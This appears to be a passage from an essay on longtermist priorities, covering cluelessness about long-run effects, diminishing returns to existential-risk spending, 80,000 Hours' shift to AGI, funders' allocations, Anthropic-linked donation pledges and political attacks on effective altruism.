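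Such effects are unlikely to cancel out, because arguments on opposite sides are rarely exactly equal in strength. Greaves and Tarsney describe a "many levers" argument: growth, population, education and norms of tolerance probably all make some difference to the far future, and nearly every choice influences at least one of them. For example, a nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive at work, and if the future is large enough, that tiny effect on growth could matter more than how the breakfast tasted. Greaves and Tarsney consider the argument suggestive but inconclusive.

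Manheim objected that the chance of Flourishing work doing good might be close to 50%. Cluelessness is a worse problem, because the evidence may not support any particular probability. Suppose a treaty will make the whole future either 1% better or 1% worse, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of the good result between 45% and 60%. The expected effect then lies anywhere between a loss of 0.1% and a gain of 0.2%. Even if the treaty would also save a thousand lives this year, we still couldn't tell whether it would do more good than harm in expectation, since 0.1% of a vast future is worth far more than a thousand lives.

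Ordinary charity has visible benefits, but its long-run effects are just as hard to judge, because saving children's lives also affects population and growth. A donor can ignore those effects only by giving up longtermism or by assuming they are small. Greaves and Tarsney mention a milder version of that assumption, in which people start out fairly confident that any one choice barely changes the odds of different long-run outcomes, and revise that view only slightly when the evidence is weak.

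That rule would reduce the estimated value of speculative projects most. The problem affects extinction prevention least, because most moral views favour it. It affects AI safety more, because safety work can speed up deployment, and it affects trajectory change most. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about attempts to permanently improve values and institutions, partly because people with opposite aims have been trying to influence both for thousands of years. They also see no clear mechanism that would make improvements last, though institutions enforced by AGI might provide one. Research can help only where evidence could reveal the direction of an effect, which is more likely for a particular safety technique than for economic growth.

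Cluelessness is therefore a good reason to prefer projects with few steps between the grant and the benefit, such as better masks. Saving the money also has uncertain long-run effects, so cluelessness is not a reason to leave it in the bank.

### Whether good options run out

Greaves and Tarsney also ask how far the case for longtermism extends beyond the next dollar spent. On the minimal version, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. On the expansive version, there are many different ways to improve the far future, the far future matters most in nearly every decision anyone makes, and this would still be true if over half of the world's income went to improving it. The usual arguments for longtermism support only the minimal version, because they concern what a little more money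 could do now.

To find when good options would run out, Greaves and Tarsney suppose that people can spend money only on present consumption or on reducing existential risk, both with logarithmic returns. The world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its income. Giving everyone $500 a year, roughly what the extremely poor live on, would take 4% of world income.

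If an extra dollar for existential risk does n times as much good as a dollar for someone in extreme poverty, the weight of existential risk relative to consumption is n × 0.001% ÷ 4%, or n ÷ 4,000. The best split is proportional to the weights, as before. Greaves and Tarsney work out the cases where n is 10 and 10,000, and the other two rows use the same method.

| Value of a dollar for existential risk, relative to a dollar for the extremely poor | Best share of world income for existential risk |
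|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

Even 0.25% is about 250 times current spending in this model, but a charity could run out of good options much sooner. The table assumes that people share all remaining income equally, so nobody is extremely poor, whereas a charity today can give money to people who live on $500 a year. If n is 10, giving to them becomes as good as spending more on existential risk once existential risk spending reaches $10 billion, a quarter of the $40 billion a year that Berger expects from AI wealth. If n is 10,000, that spending would have to reach $10 trillion. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe n is 10 or less and others that it is 10,000 or more, and they think the evidence is compatible with both views.

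The decline may also be slower than the formula implies. *small donors can still have a significant impact* argues that a growing field may find good opportunities quickly enough to offset much of the effect of extra money. That seems more likely for trajectory change, where few people have looked, than for the established parts of AI safety.

If direct work on existential risk runs out of good projects, longtermists would have to decide what to fund next. Greaves and Tarsney describe a bleak world in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, and live on rice and beans. They find it less plausible than a world in which direct projects need only a small share of income and the next best investments are good government, education and a healthy economy. Those investments would lower existential risk and improve life for people alive now, so a longtermist with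 unlimited money might spend it much as someone who cared only about the present would.

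## Why organisations narrow their aim, and what they have chosen

Few longtermist organisations recalculate every year how best to divide their effort among broad aims. Most choose a narrower goal, such as getting more people into AI safety jobs, and trust that reaching it will improve the long-term future. The head of 80,000 Hours' website team has argued that this is unavoidable, because nobody can aim directly at "the good" and every organisation therefore needs an intermediate goal. On this view, strategy consists of choosing an intermediate goal that contributes a lot to the final aim.

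### What a narrow goal gains and costs

Progress towards a narrow goal is easier to measure. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, began as a student side project with five fellows in its first cohort. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. No one could produce a similar figure for the value of the future. But the 80% figure only measures employment, and it would be just as high if none of the alumni's research made AI safer.

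A narrow aim also makes hiring easier. An organisation that wants to test AI models can advertise for machine learning engineers and tell which candidates are good, whereas there are no obvious qualifications for raising the expected value of the future. A narrow aim can also be explained to donors and journalists in a sentence. People with very different ideas of a good future can support it, which was also an advantage of Maxipok.

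The main drawback of a narrow goal is that an organisation may keep pursuing it after the reasons for it no longer hold. Suppose a narrow goal lets an organisation do 1.5 units of good a year instead of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that the goal stops being a good one, perhaps because governments take over the work, after which it yields only 0.3 units a year. After t years the organisation can expect to do 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.9ᵗ units a year, which falls below 1 after about five years, or after a little more than two if the annual chance is 20%. An organisation that checked its goal every year, and switched when the goal failed, would keep most of the advantage.

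Switching focus gets harder as an organisation hires, though. Someone who joined to prevent AI takeover has years of training in that field and may never have cared about the wider aim. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes this happening across AI safety, which has built its own recruitment programmes and now attracts many people who worry about AI but have no particular interest in effective altruism. If new evidence favoured work on laws for digital minds over alignment, these recruits would have less reason to move than people who had joined out of concern for the long-term future.

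### Nanda's pitch

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda proposed narrowing the message as well as the work. Introductory courses on effective altruism spent a lot of time on future generations and moral philosophy, which Nanda considered a distraction. Nanda thought that if a problem has a 1% chance of causing extinction within someone's lifetime and fewer than 500 people are working on it, that is reason enough to work on it, whatever one believes about people in a million years.

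Nanda argued that newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas, so a teacher should start with the one that affects their actions most. People who believe that AI and engineered pandemics could kill everyone will agree with most of what longtermists recommend, while those who accept longtermism but think AI is harmless will reject most of it. Nanda thought facts were easier to argue about than ethics. Nanda also worried that the usual courses were losing people who feared extinction but disliked being told that helping people alive today is practically worthless.

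One forum user objected that a problem's size and neglect aren't enough reason to work on it, because people also need a plan that would make it smaller. Many people in AI safety and biosecurity think careless work makes the danger worse. Pointing to size and neglect also gives people who already work on factory farming no reason to switch, since that problem is important and neglected too.

Another critic estimated the cost of saving a life by reducing extinction risk. If $100 billion lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and one counted seven generations of eight billion people, each life saved would cost about $1,780. A good malaria charity needed about $4,500 to save a life, and the critic considered the two roughly comparable, given how uncertain the first figure was. If only people alive now count, the cost rises to $12,500 per life. Another user replied that the 0.1-point reduction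 would cost less than $10 billion, which brings that figure below $1,250. Without longtermism, then, the case for changing careers can depend on an estimate on which informed people differ by at least a factor of ten.

Longtermism also affects what people do once they have joined. A biosecurity researcher who cares mainly about the next two centuries would work on pandemics that might kill a billion people, while a longtermist would concentrate on those that might kill everyone. Nanda guessed that the broader work might be 3 to 30 times less efficient by longtermist standards, but thought this was acceptable because nobody knows exactly how to prevent only the worst disasters. A critic replied that if one week of reading could make someone ten times as effective, the course should obviously keep that week. Nanda mostly agreed, and was happy for courses to teach extinction risk first and make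 clear that people can work on it without being longtermists.

That is a sensible way to recruit people for work on survival, but a poor way to recruit for trajectory change, which makes little sense to someone who doesn't care about the distant future. Whoever sets the organisation's budget still needs the philosophy, because knowing which problems might kill everyone doesn't help them choose between a stockpile of masks and a law on digital minds.

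### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it kept researching and promoting careers in many other fields. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its active effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. Laws and norms for AI were still unsettled, so people had a chance to influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

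80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and went on listing other jobs, but set a higher bar for including them. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff would judge projects by how much they would help AI go better, a wider test than whether they were about AI, so advice on biosecurity in a world with advanced AI still qualified. It described the decision to focus on AI as a bet that might fail, admitted that other problems would become more neglected, and encouraged others to start career services for biosecurity and nuclear security.

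One forum user supported the new work but wanted it to have a separate name. The user argued that a career service covering many causes, with thirteen years of refinement and public trust behind it, would be very hard to replace. The user also argued that if AGI is only five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics need to do their best work now, including those who doubt the forecast. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it also had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the site didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. The staff member added that the change was smaller than it looked, because the career guide would still teach readers to compare causes for themselves.

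Others were unhappy with how 80,000 Hours made the change. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a young forum user called BiologyTranslated complained that there had been no public warning or consultation. The user had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity after finding 80,000 Hours' list of world problems and receiving its career coaching, and would probably have given up on effective altruism if the site had offered only AI. One reply argued that the movement's institutions and most influential members had emphasised AI for years, so an honest announcement made it easier for young people to form their own opinions. BiologyTranslated partly accepted this.

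Another commenter doubted that a few months' notice would have done much beyond soften the shock. But as BiologyTranslated pointed out, notice would also have given other career advisers time to prepare. The gap may now be closing, as Coefficient Giving supports the career advice organisations Probably Good and High Impact Professionals and is expanding the fund that pays for such work.

The most serious weakness was that 80,000 Hours didn't say what would make it reverse the decision. It set a fairly high threshold for changing course and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but its announcement didn't name any. One of its original reasons has since weakened. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade. According to a footnote, 80,000 Hours thinks AGI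 is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%.

Keeping the strategy after this change is defensible. AGI in 2033 would still arrive early in most readers' careers, and the later date gives newcomers more time to train. But 80,000 Hours didn't state in advance what would make it reconsider, so outsiders can't tell how far the forecast would have to move. It could have promised, for example, to review the strategy if its own median date for AGI moved past 2040.

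80,000 Hours' May 2026 strategy focuses on existential-scale problems from advanced AI, such as power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. The organisation still calls itself cause-neutral and says its priorities would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem.

This is broader than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. A lawyer who works to prevent an AI-enabled coup is partly working on trajectory change, and a biologist who helps detect pathogens designed with AI is lowering the risk of a pandemic. Cause prioritisation has also continued within the narrower goal. After the change, the chief executive, Niel Bowerman, spent several weeks considering how to rank coups, the rights of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. The published strategy's examples leave out digital minds, so someone who read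 only that might not think of working on them.

The head of the website team worries that some readers will take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it does much good. The team therefore wants the site to explain that AI matters and also to teach people to think impartially and compare options. It accepts that this will make the site more complicated and put some readers off.

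### Forethought and Rethink Priorities

Forethought has narrowed its aim differently, by studying how to improve the futures in which humanity survives and leaving most technical work on preventing takeover to others. Its research is harder to turn into grants than a list of open alignment problems. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger is glad that Forethought and METR give people somewhere to do big-picture research on AI. But in a letter, Berger also describes a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and mentions rebuilding an internal research team to close it.

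Rethink Priorities has kept several causes. Its co-founder and chief executive, Marcus Davis, argues that funders need to understand the trade-offs between areas, and that an organisation can do the most good by entering a field such as digital consciousness before it becomes crowded. These are its estimated expenses for 2025, apart from $1.9 million for core operations:

| Area | Expenses in 2025 | Share |
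|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | 42% |
| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | 27% |
| Worldview investigations, including digital minds | $825,000 | 22% |
| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | 9% |
| AI strategy | $25,000 | 1% |

Rethink Priorities' AI strategy team was new, and the organisation hoped to raise another $525,000 for it by the end of 2026. The Institute for AI Policy & Strategy, which it had supported, was about to become independent. A longtermist who gives to Rethink Priorities without restrictions therefore supports an organisation that works mostly on other things, although its comparisons of causes may also help longtermists.

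Breadth also depends on donors. Most of Rethink Priorities' money is restricted to a particular project or cause, and Davis says that flexible donations paid for the start of some of its most influential work, including its early research on digital consciousness. Even if an organisation wants to compare every cause, its donors' restrictions can determine how it divides its effort. Rethink Priorities now also offers personal advice to donors, hoping to reach new ones before they settle on a cause.

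### Where Coefficient Giving's money goes

Coefficient Giving affects the field's overall split the most because it gives far more than the organisations above spend. The figures below come from its own publications: Berger's letter, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, its announcement about GiveWell, and a copy of its biosecurity page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

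| Area | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All giving | Over $1 billion | 2025 |
| Technical AI safety | $157 million | 2025 |
| Global health and farm animals | Over $400 million | 2025 |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Over $260 million | All years to March 2026 |
| Other work on global catastrophic risks | Over $400 million | All years |
| GiveWell's recommendations in global health | $1 billion | Committed for 2026 |

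The last three rows can't be compared with the 2025 figures because they cover other periods. Technical AI safety received at most about 16% of the money in 2025, but this leaves out AI governance. Adding up the published grants also gives too low a figure for AI because, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out, some grants aren't public. None of these categories is for trajectory change or cause prioritisation research, so it is hard to say how much either receives. Some trajectory work may get money under other names. For instance, EA Funds' new AI fund will support work on governance after AGI.

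Spending on technical AI safety more than tripled from $46 million in 2024. If returns were logarithmic and nobody else funded the field, the next dollar would be worth less than a third as much as before. But Berger thinks the opportunities have grown too. More capable models made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so by early 2025 the field lacked money and people more than it lacked good research ideas.

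Coefficient Giving is spending more on the present despite its worry about AI. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion because it expects many new donors to support global health later. This is a one-off increase, and about as much as it gave to all causes combined in 2025.

Berger also wants the staff to think less about the value of the next dollar and more about whole problems. Coefficient Giving has usually tried to spend until another dollar would do equal good in each area. But some of its best grants were possible only because staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation themselves. Berger's example of the right attitude is Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity work and has a plan for the worst pandemics that covers protective equipment, safer buildings, detection and medical treatments. Someone with such a specific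 goal can build what is missing instead of waiting for applications. Berger also sees a danger that a funder with its own plan will start to treat grantees as subcontractors and stop learning from them.

There is less good evidence about how other people in the field would divide the money. The EA Forum's vote in March 2025 compared only two aims and has no published totals. A more useful survey would ask people how they would divide the next $100 million among the four aims, and which one they are paid to work on.

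### Money from Anthropic

The money that Anthropic and its staff have promised could soon exceed all of this. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund that it owns, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price of $87.64 a share. About half its employees have pledged shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. TechCrunch estimated that these pledges and the fund were worth $156 billion in total when the shares traded at roughly $95. At the 23 November price, the total was about $144 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, which is not included in that total, but Anthropic's prospectus describes this promise as voluntary and revocable.

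Every dollar off Anthropic's share price therefore removes about $1.6 billion from what charities might receive, which gives them a reason to hope the company does well. If an international pause on AI development would halve the share price, a research group that recommended a pause would be recommending a policy that takes $72 billion from the money its field hopes to share. Even an honest group might then find it more pleasant to study how to make AI safer than whether to stop building it.

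Defenders can point to the number of donors, but having many donors protects a charity from one person's whims much better than from a fall in Anthropic's share price. Pollard reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and quotes charities that hope for money for extreme poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says that since the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, once among the movement's largest backers, effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But employees who disagree about charity still own the same shares, and about half of the $144 billion belongs to the company's own fund.

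Coefficient Giving has a similar problem. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the private motive, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### Ties to AI companies

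Critics think the movement has become too close to AI companies in other ways. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has also become too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objects to how much wealth Anthropic's stock-market listing has given employees who sympathise with the movement.

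People move between funders and companies. Joe Carlsmith, who led research at Open Philanthropy on the beliefs behind its choice of causes, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Berger writes that some people Coefficient Giving wants to hire could earn millions a year doing safety work at an AI company, and consider that work about as useful as making grants. Someone who might apply to such a company next year has a reason to prefer aims the company shares, such as more reliable models, over aims it would resist, such as strict limits on training.

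The best answer is that some important work can only happen inside the companies. Carlsmith's new job is an example, because shaping a model's character is one of the clearest ways to influence what comes after AGI. Companies may also support rules that bind them. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company can choose to fund the safeguards it finds easiest to accept. 80,000 Hours recognises that people at AI companies can do a lot of accidental harm, and thinks they need an especially firm commitment to doing good. A funder could add a more practical protection by asking people who own no shares in AI companies, and don't plan to work for one, to review its decisions on whether to support a pause.

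### Political attacks

In September 2026 several officials in the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration wants to avoid regulating AI because it fears falling behind China and hurting the stock market. Discrediting the people who warn about AI could weaken support for new laws. The movement is an easy target because most of its members lean left (70% in a 2024 survey).

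The attacks may not be working on the public. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the attacks could still change what organisations do. A charity that needs access to American officials might drop its work on regulation, or keep only technical projects that nobody in government objects to. Another might ally itself with the administration's opponents, which would make it harder to win support from both parties later. Preventing extinction usually attracts a wide range of allies, but it attracts fewer once a government treats concern about extinction as a sign of disloyalty.

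Olvera answers the attacks by pointing out that most of the movement has little to do with AI doom. GiveWell's work has saved about 340,000 lives, and effective altruists have also funded a malaria vaccine trial and sewage testing for new diseases. Even within AI safety, Olvera considers people who put the chance of human extinction above 50% a loud minority, and suspects that many of them privately believe the figure is lower but express certainty to make others act. If that is true, it weakens a pitch that relies on the size of the risk, because anyone who notices the exaggeration has a reason to distrust the rest of the pitch.

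This defence could also narrow the movement's aims. Bed nets and vaccines are easy to justify in a newspaper, while research on wild animals or on futures full of suffering sounds odd. Olvera isn't drawn to such research but supports it, arguing that universities also fund obscure subjects and that some of the research may turn out to matter. An organisation that cut whatever sounded strangest would probably start with digital minds and the ownership of other star systems, where it has the fewest allies and hardly anyone else would continue the work.
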